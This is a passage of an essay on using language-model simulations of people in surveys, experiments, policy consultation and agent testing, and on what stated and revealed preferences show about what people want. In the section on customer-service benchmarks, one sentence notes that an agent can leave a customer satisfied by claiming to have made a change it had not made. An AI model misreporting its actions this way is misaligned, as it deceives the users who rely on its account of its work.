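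Dictator games offer a simple template for comparing hypothetical choices with real ones. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people to divide £1 and randomly assigned them to real payment, a one-in-ten chance of payment, or no payment. A version with larger stakes, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, found that a chance of payment worked much like certain payment at low stakes but not at higher ones. The instructions for the hypothetical choice should include a sentence such as "unfortunately, the money is not real", because standard instructions left many people expecting payment.

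Testing whether a treatment affects statements and behaviour differently means comparing two treatment effects. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size.

No published study seems to have run the whole test. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that builds synthetic respondents, propose something close to it. They would compare the gap between simulated people's answers and real people's behaviour with the gap between real people's answers and behaviour. If the two gaps match, the simulation reproduces S well. To find out whether the model can also predict R, researchers would still have to ask it about behaviour separately. Kutzner and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, synthetic samples have been checked against behaviour only in laboratory tasks and economic games. The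 field megastudies are an exception, but Hewitt and colleagues had no matching data on human intentions.

The closest study in practice is Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, in which five older open-weight models predicted how users of digital programmes for quitting smoking or improving well-being would respond to, for example, a persuasive message. Human raters did the same task with the same information. The models did about as well as the raters, and both fell short of the real data, which suggests that the task itself is part of the difficulty. But the raters were predicting an imaginary user's behaviour, not stating what they would do themselves. In most of the programmes, the "behaviour" was also self-reported, as a rating of effort from 0 to 10.

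Two human experiments that Gai and colleagues (2026) registered in July may provide more human data. The registration has the same title as Wang and colleagues' study of economic games, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. The experiments are meant to test whether design choices that may affect models have comparable effects on people. The main outcome of the first experiment is how consistent participants' choices are, which can't show whether people or models become less generous when the money is real.

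### Correcting predictions with past behaviour

A researcher can use a model's predictions without knowing why they are wrong, provided that real outcomes show how to correct them. Persson and colleagues work out when this is valid by borrowing from medical trials, where a quick laboratory measure often stands in for a slower clinical result. The researcher collects both M and R for people in past experiments and estimates a calibration function:

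μ(x, m) = average R among people with characteristics x and prediction m

She then runs the new experiment on the model alone and corrects each prediction before comparing the groups:

estimated effect on R = average μ with the treatment − average μ without it

The model's predictions don't have to be on the right scale. If it predicts $8 for people who give $2.50, μ converts the $8 to $2.50. But the estimate is correct only under two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability.

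Surrogacy means that the prediction captures everything about the treatment that matters for behaviour. Among people with the same characteristics and the same prediction, those who received the treatment must behave like those who didn't:

E[R | treatment, x, m] = E[R | x, m]

Suppose a clinic sends one vaccination reminder a week ahead and another on the morning of the appointment, and the model puts the likelihood of vaccination at 63 out of 100 for both. If the second reminder brings in more people, surrogacy fails because timing affects behaviour in a way the prediction does not capture.

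Comparability means μ is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Suppose that in past reminder experiments, a 3-point rise in the predicted likelihood went with one more vaccination per 100 people. If the clinic now offers patients $20, a 3-point rise might go with four more vaccinations, and the old μ would badly understate the effect. Changes to the language model can also alter this relationship. Spotify warns that a calibration function learned today may be invalid in six months, because providers update and replace their models.

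Persson and colleagues used artificial data to test violations of each assumption. When they added an effect on the outcome that bypassed the prediction, the corrected estimate fell short of the true value by about 0.4 for every unit of that effect. The error also grew in proportion to the change they made in the slope linking predictions to outcomes.

Researchers can test surrogacy on treatments they have already tried. They apply μ to data they didn't use to estimate it and check whether the average corrected prediction equals the average real outcome, separately for treated and untreated people. A clear difference refutes the assumption, as long as μ is well estimated. For the Upworthy headlines, the straight-line correction failed this test by 3.8 standard errors. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because surrogacy can hold for old treatments and fail for a new one.

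Running this test for a new treatment requires R from people who received it, and a researcher who had those outcomes could estimate the effect directly. Comparability also requires new values of R, to check whether μ has changed.

Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that arises when the new cases only partly resemble the old ones:

error ≤ 2B(D₀ + D₁)

B is the largest absolute value the outcome can take. D₀ and D₁ measure how much the distributions of old and new cases differ in the untreated and treated groups, respectively, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a yes-or-no outcome coded as −0.5 and 0.5, B is 0.5. If D₀ and D₁ are both 0.05, the limit is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of many reminders. The limit also assumes that μ hasn't changed.

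### Combining a small human sample with many predictions

A researcher who has some human outcomes from the new experiment itself no longer needs surrogacy or comparability. Hullman and colleagues contrast using these outcomes with looser strategies such as "validate-then-simulate", in which a researcher shows that a model matches people in one setting and then lets it replace them in related ones. Even small errors can bias the estimated treatment effect if they are related to the treatment. If a model's predictions are $1 too high for treated visitors and $1 too low for untreated ones, its average error can be zero while its treatment effect is wrong by $2. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which predictions that were 90% accurate still produced a bias of about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

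In another strategy, "simulate-then-validate", researchers use the model to choose among ideas and then test the promising ones on people. A bad prediction may waste an experiment or cause them to overlook a good idea, but the final estimate still comes from human data. The screening works worst for small effects. In one set of simulations that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

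Statistical calibration uses human outcomes and predictions together. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

estimate = Ȳ − λ(F̄ₙ − F̄_N)

Ȳ is the average outcome in a sample of n people, and F̄ₙ is the average prediction for those people. F̄_N is the average prediction for a much larger group from the same population, and λ is the weight given to the predictions.

Suppose 200 visitors to a park give $2.43 on average, and a model predicts an average of $8.10 for them and $7.90 for 20,000 other visitors. The predictions are more than $5 too high, but that error cancels out when we subtract one predicted average from the other. The 20-cent difference is how much more generous the 200 visitors seem than visitors in general. If λ, the weight given to this difference, is 0.3, the estimate falls by 6 cents to $2.37. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise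 as possible, so if the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average.

This works even if the model is badly biased, but the sample and the larger group must come from the same population, or the researcher must know how to reweight them. The model also must not have been trained on the data being analysed.

The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes across people. With a very large number of predictions, a sample of n people is worth about

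n / (1 − r²)

people. If r is 0.2, a sample of 1,000 is worth 1,042, and if r is 0.5, it is worth 1,333. Gains in practice have been modest too. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and others added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which gave them the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions.

Randomised experiments can use the same idea. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider trials in which researchers have predictions for everyone but outcomes for only some. They derive estimators of the average treatment effect that are unbiased even in small samples, and use the predictions to reduce variance. The estimators are unbiased because of the trial's design, even if the model's predictions are inaccurate.

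### Calibrating on survey answers

All of these methods correct a model towards what the researcher measured in people. If the human outcomes are survey answers, μ is the average *statement* among people with a given prediction, and the corrected treatment effect is the effect on S. Neither this correction nor the 0.56 scaling factor for GPT-4's survey effects removes hypothetical bias. At Poás, even a model calibrated perfectly on hypothetical donations would estimate the effect of the suggested amount at more than four times its real size, and a larger survey would make that estimate more precise without reducing the error.

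Some of the most encouraging results come from comparing simulations with people's stated answers. The moral dilemmas in Broska and colleagues' example were hypothetical. Kutzner and colleagues cite work by Krsteski and others in which uncorrected simulations left a bias of 24% to 86% in population estimates, and a small human sample reduced it to below 5%. According to Hullman and colleagues, Krsteski's team used two large social surveys, so the remaining bias is also measured against what people said.

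An example from Kutzner and colleagues shows why it matters which human data a simulation is calibrated on. An electricity supplier wants to know whether a new tariff would move electric-car charging to hours when renewable power is plentiful. It could survey customers about whether they would change their habits, or read their meters. Suppose a simulation predicts that 40% of households would shift their charging, 30% say they would, and 12% actually do. Calibrating on the survey lowers the estimate to 30%, while calibrating on the meter readings lowers it to 12%.

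The supplier could offer the tariff to 300 randomly chosen households, keep another 300 on the old one, and combine their meter readings with predictions for its other customers. It should check the correction separately for households without a private charger, because a figure that is right on average can be far too high for people who depend on public charging points. It could also ask a random half of the households beforehand what they expect to do. It would then have S, M and R for the same people and could see whether the model adds anything to their own answers. Comparing the two halves' meter readings would show whether stating an intention changed what people did.

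## What simulated answers can tell alignment about what people want

Developers of AI systems often need to know what people want, not just what they will do, because alignment usually means getting a system to act as its users or the public would want. Nobody can observe this directly, so developers rely on ratings, surveys and records of use. Simulated people now supply some of this evidence by judging models' behaviour, answering questions about rules for AI, and playing the users in agents' training and tests.

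### Simulated judges

Companies train language models partly on human judgements of their answers. Because human judges are slow and expensive, researchers use other models as judges. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), for example, GPT-4o and two small open models rate prompts from 14 areas of safety. The prompts are meant to cover the concerns of people who differ in gender, race, age and education.

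Researchers can check such a judge only against human ratings, and these may disagree. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) adjusted a model to imitate people's ratings of harms from AI, such as unemployment and political manipulation. The average reliability of the human ratings was 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If that figure describes a single rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

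0.07k / (1 + 0.07(k − 1))

and it would take about 53 raters per scenario to reach 0.8. The researchers did collect more ratings for three of the harms. But averaging helps only when the disagreement is noise. If one rater fears mass unemployment and another welcomes it, their average describes neither of them.

Tests of simulated judges have had mixed results. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tried five models as raters and found no sign that they favoured their own outputs. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) tested whether simulated opinions for use in content moderation and fact-checking were logically consistent and matched what stakeholders expected. None of the nine models passed in full.

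In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people rated a customer-service agent they had just used, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overstated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale and the agent's overall quality by 18%. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again. Even the human answer to that last question is a stated preference, so a company has to track later use to find out whether customers come back.

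### Simulated publics

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs international consultations about AI, has built a test for models that forecast public opinion. The test, described in CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, gives a model a group's answers to earlier questions. The group might be young urban American women. The model then predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question, such as how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with a chatbot.

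Surveys about regulation have the same kind of target. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows human respondents two hypothetical regulations and asks which they prefer. The regulations differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms write them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally.

In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) based 3,200 personas on Canadian respondents to an international survey of adult skills. They had GPT-5-mini answer as each persona, rating 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy for support and personal benefit. The ratings fell in the upper half of the scale 99.5% of the time for support but only 56.4% of the time for personal benefit. Personas who had never used a digital device supported the policies 90.4% of the time but expected to benefit only 12.3% of the time.

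No human sample rated the same policies, and Das and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of Canadian opinion. Almost every persona gave almost every policy the same rating, so the ratings can't help a government choose among the policies. The personas' explanations are more useful. In them, the personas mention paper forms, telephone help and paid time for training, and an official could ask real people whether these matter.

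Simulated answers can also be less favourable to AI than real ones. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models answer a European Union survey about AI at work, using the profiles of more than 10,000 real respondents. All four understated people's acceptance of specific workplace uses of AI, by between 0.26 and 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 4. It would therefore be wrong to correct simulated opinions by assuming that models are always too favourable to AI.

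Claude Sonnet 4.6 still ordered the 27 countries fairly well on this question, with a correlation of 0.65 between simulated and real averages, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a simulated sample for its intended use. Claude's answers might help an official decide which countries to study first, but they would mislead an official who wanted to know whether most workers accept a particular use.

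### Agents that speak for people

An AI agent can also represent a real person. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google DeepMind in which an agent interviews someone and then argues for them in a discussion that produces a policy. The researchers developed it with simulated people, who were very easy to please. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, their agents always agreed at the earliest opportunity. The researchers had to change the task to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

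Anthis and colleagues then tested the system on 746 real people. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 when participants personally joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On this scale, being represented closed about half of the gap between the other two options. They report that it closed 68%, based on a separate questionnaire.

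The discussions also changed people's minds. Participants' own budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part directly and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of this movement is probably ordinary inconsistency, but the difference between the two averages was statistically significant. An agent that faithfully defends what someone said in an interview can't represent what that person would have concluded after hearing the arguments. Anthis and colleagues recommend the method as a way to amplify human input, not to replace it.

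### Simulated users

An agent that books flights or handles returns has to be tested in conversation, and developers usually have a language model play the customer. To check this practice, Zhou and colleagues compared 451 human users with 31 simulated ones, all working with the same agent (GPT-5.2) on τ-bench, a widely used set of 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated people made the tasks easier, and with the most helpful one the agent completed 77.8%. Its failure rate fell from 36.4% to 22.2%, so a developer who relied on that simulator would have missed about two-fifths of the failures.

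This may be because GPT-4o and people behaved differently in the conversations. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15%. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people waited for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators were more likely to try another approach. An agent trained with simulated customers may never learn to deal with vague or angry people.

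Making the simulators more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Another approach is to train models on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of research on simulated environments, reports that one such project found its more realistic users substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success when they tested a model from this project, but they attributed this to the model's difficulty in following the task instructions, which can make a task harder without making the simulator more like a person.

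Simulated users are too easy on average, but not on every task. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated and real users on 18 of the shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of American users. On tasks it had completed in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of this pattern is chance, because they sorted the tasks by only five runs each. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time.

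The differences between groups of users are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated users also represented the second group less accurately.

The human users in both studies were also acting. They followed a script about an order or a flight that wasn't theirs, and lost nothing if the agent got it wrong. Their messages are real behaviour in a conversation, but the stakes are hypothetical, and someone about to lose the price of a ticket might be less patient than they were.

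People's satisfaction isn't a perfect standard for these agents either. When τ-bench's automatic check recorded a failure, the human users judged the task successful 70.6% of the time. The check was probably too strict in some of these cases, and researchers have found errors in the benchmark. But a customer who wants an order changed can also leave satisfied because the agent said it had made the change when it hadn't.

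### Approval and conduct

For some decisions, stated preferences are the right thing to measure. Whether a company should be allowed to use AI to screen job applicants is a question about what people think is fair, which can't be learned from what they buy. The useful statements are those people make after hearing and considering the arguments, not their first reactions.

Other decisions depend on what people do. For example, a developer may need to know how much people will pay for an assistant, which messages they will let it read, or how many mistakes it can make before they stop using it.

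People can give different answers about what is acceptable in general and what they would consider doing themselves. Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that nearly one in five people find it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, while just over one in ten would consider it themselves if AI became advanced enough. Neither figure shows how many people will form such relationships.

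### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

The best-known case of this kind concerns driverless cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans about cars that must kill either their passenger or pedestrians. In the first, 76% of participants said it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

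Participants were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with another person, such as a family member. Their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs, and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more lives. In the fourth survey, they divided 100 points among ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

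It is tempting to read this as a gap between S and R, but nobody bought a car. Both answers were statements, one about a rule for everyone and one about the participant's own purchase. They needn't conflict. Suppose everyone rides and walks equally often, each car has a small chance q of facing a choice between its one passenger and ten pedestrians, and all a person wants is to stay alive. Her risk of dying in such a case is then:

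| | All other cars protect their passengers | All other cars minimise deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Her car protects her | 10q | 0 |
| Her car minimises deaths | 11q | q |

She is safer in a car that protects her, whatever other people buy. Yet she is ten times safer if every car minimises deaths than if every car protects its passenger. Because she wants to be safe, she could approve of a rule that cars minimise deaths, hope that others follow it, and still buy the protective car. A manufacturer that looked only at sales would wrongly conclude that she prefers roads full of protective cars.

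The survey results contradict this reasoning's prediction that she would welcome a law imposing the rule on everyone. Average agreement with enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint in every scenario of the fifth survey. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. People may dislike a government deciding who dies, or they may find it easier to picture their own child in the car than themselves on the pavement. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

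Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law could lead to more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. How many more depends on R. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year and driverless cars would prevent 90% of them. For each percentage point of drivers the law deterred, nine more people would die each year. If the ratings of 59 and 21 were the percentages of drivers who would switch, the law would lead to 342 more deaths a year, before counting any pedestrians it saved. If it deterred only one driver in a hundred, it would lead to nine, and might well save more people than that. A simulation that reproduced 59 and 21 exactly would not show whether the law would cause more deaths than it prevented. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) similarly cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, because the answers may not reflect the real situation.

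### When choices misreport wants

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people's choices can also be misleading about what they want. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma may cooperate because they follow a social norm. Both end up better off by their own selfish standards, but they act as if each cared about the other, so an observer who infers their preferences from their choices will get them wrong. Sen concluded that economists had overstated the difficulty of learning what people want by talking to them, and understated the difficulty of inferring it from behaviour.

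Beshears, Choi and colleagues list more ordinary reasons for error, and several apply to software. Someone who never changes a data-sharing setting may not know it exists. Someone who accepts 40 pages of terms probably hasn't weighed them. If every available assistant records conversations, using one doesn't show that a person is happy to be recorded.

Social media shows that a system that learns from behaviour alone can choose things people don't prefer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose with the most recent posts from the accounts users followed. The algorithm, which was optimised for clicks, replies and similar behaviour, showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by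 what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but risked showing them more posts they already agreed with.

Even when money is at stake, people can seem to want opposite things depending on which choice they are offered. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for a few weeks while their friends stayed on it. The same students would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. As with the cars, a person's choice shows what she wants given what others do, and a different arrangement might suit her better.

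Real choices don't adequately reveal some of what people want. For example, nobody chooses between two complete lives. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, point out that economists usually estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. This method relies on unusual workers and on small differences in risk, which people judge badly. The study instead asked Americans and GPT-5.4 to read pairs of short life stories and say which life they would prefer for themselves. The lives differed in income, length, hardship at work and other respects.

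Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about two-thirds of the time, so it was a better predictor of that person's choice than another person's choice was. When people were asked again four weeks later, they gave the same answer 74% of the time. The human results were unpublished when GPT-5.4 made its choices, so it could not have memorised them.

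The model did less well at estimating how much of one thing people would give up for another. When it answered immediately, its values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, they were off by 50% to 150%, even though it predicted people's choices slightly better. Telling it about the respondent's family and attitudes made no meaningful difference.

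Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that novels, obituaries and online discussions of regret may sometimes reveal more about what people value than their behaviour does, because temptation and inattention affect behaviour. This argument is reasonable for some kinds of writing, since people who write about a career they regret know something they didn't know when they chose it. But obituaries flatter their subjects, and the human answers in the study were hypothetical too. The researchers acknowledge that models may be reproducing shared biases rather than preferences.

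Defenders of revealed preference can reply that people say what sounds good when they don't have to act on it. A user who says she wants fewer angry posts, for example, may be describing the person she would like to be. FeldmanHall's experiment with money and electric shocks supports them on this point. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants who tended to present themselves in a flattering light also reported more satisfaction with every process.

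That ambition may still be part of what she wants. A site could test this by giving her an easy way to act on it, such as a setting that hides angry posts, and seeing whether she turns the setting on and leaves it on for a month. That is a real choice, made at a calmer moment than the decision to click, so it is better evidence of W than either her clicks or her answer to a survey, though she may forget the setting is there.

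### Matching the evidence to the decision

| Decision | Most useful evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rule for AI is acceptable | Statements made after hearing the arguments (S) | People endorse whatever sounds responsible |
| How many people will buy or use a system | Purchases and use (R) | Past behaviour may not carry over to a new product |
| How much data or authority people will hand to an agent | Choices with their own data and accounts (R), and whether they later reverse them | Defaults and ignorance pass for consent |
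| What a feed or an assistant should aim for | Behaviour, stated wishes and later regrets together | Any one of them becomes a target that the system can exploit |
| How an agent copes with customers | Conversations with people whose own problem is at stake (R) | Satisfied customers may not have got what they asked for |

Simulated people could enter any row of this table, and researchers disagree about how far to rely on them.

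Some researchers would use simulated answers as a first screen. Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using models for cheap pilot studies that show which questions are worth asking a human sample. Zhou and colleagues would have developers use simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Such a screen supports only the modest claim that an idea is worth testing or that an agent can handle a particular simulator. If personas express satisfaction with every draft, their answers don't help distinguish a good policy from a bad one, and tests with a patient simulated customer won't reveal that an agent fails with impatient people. The screen may also wrongly reject an idea that nobody then tests.

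Others would calibrate models on consequential choices. With enough records of real behaviour, such a model can forecast what similar people will do in a similar situation, which companies need for pricing or planning. But the model also learns people's mistakes. A model calibrated on clicks would recommend the angry posts people click on, and one calibrated on car sales would fail to capture people's wish for safer roads. There may also be no behaviour to calibrate on for a rule that doesn't exist yet.

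The most cautious position is to rely only on answers from people. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) reach a similar conclusion after four experiments with popular methods. Their report comes from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer. Asking people supports claims about what those people said or did, but it doesn't close the gap between their answers and what they want. It also leaves out those who don't take part. Morris and colleagues note that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts, and Das and colleagues note that the consultation on Canada's AI strategy collected answers from people who chose to respond. Insisting on human answers can also mean that many questions never get asked.

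For prices and product tests, the choice between these positions depends mostly on accuracy and cost, and a good enough forecast could settle it. For rules, accuracy isn't enough, because even a perfect forecast of a vote gives nobody the chance to object, hear the other side or change their mind. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can blur the line between measuring public opinion and manufacturing it. If a government announces that 70% of simulated citizens approve of its AI law, the figure may be correct and also persuade some real citizens to go along.
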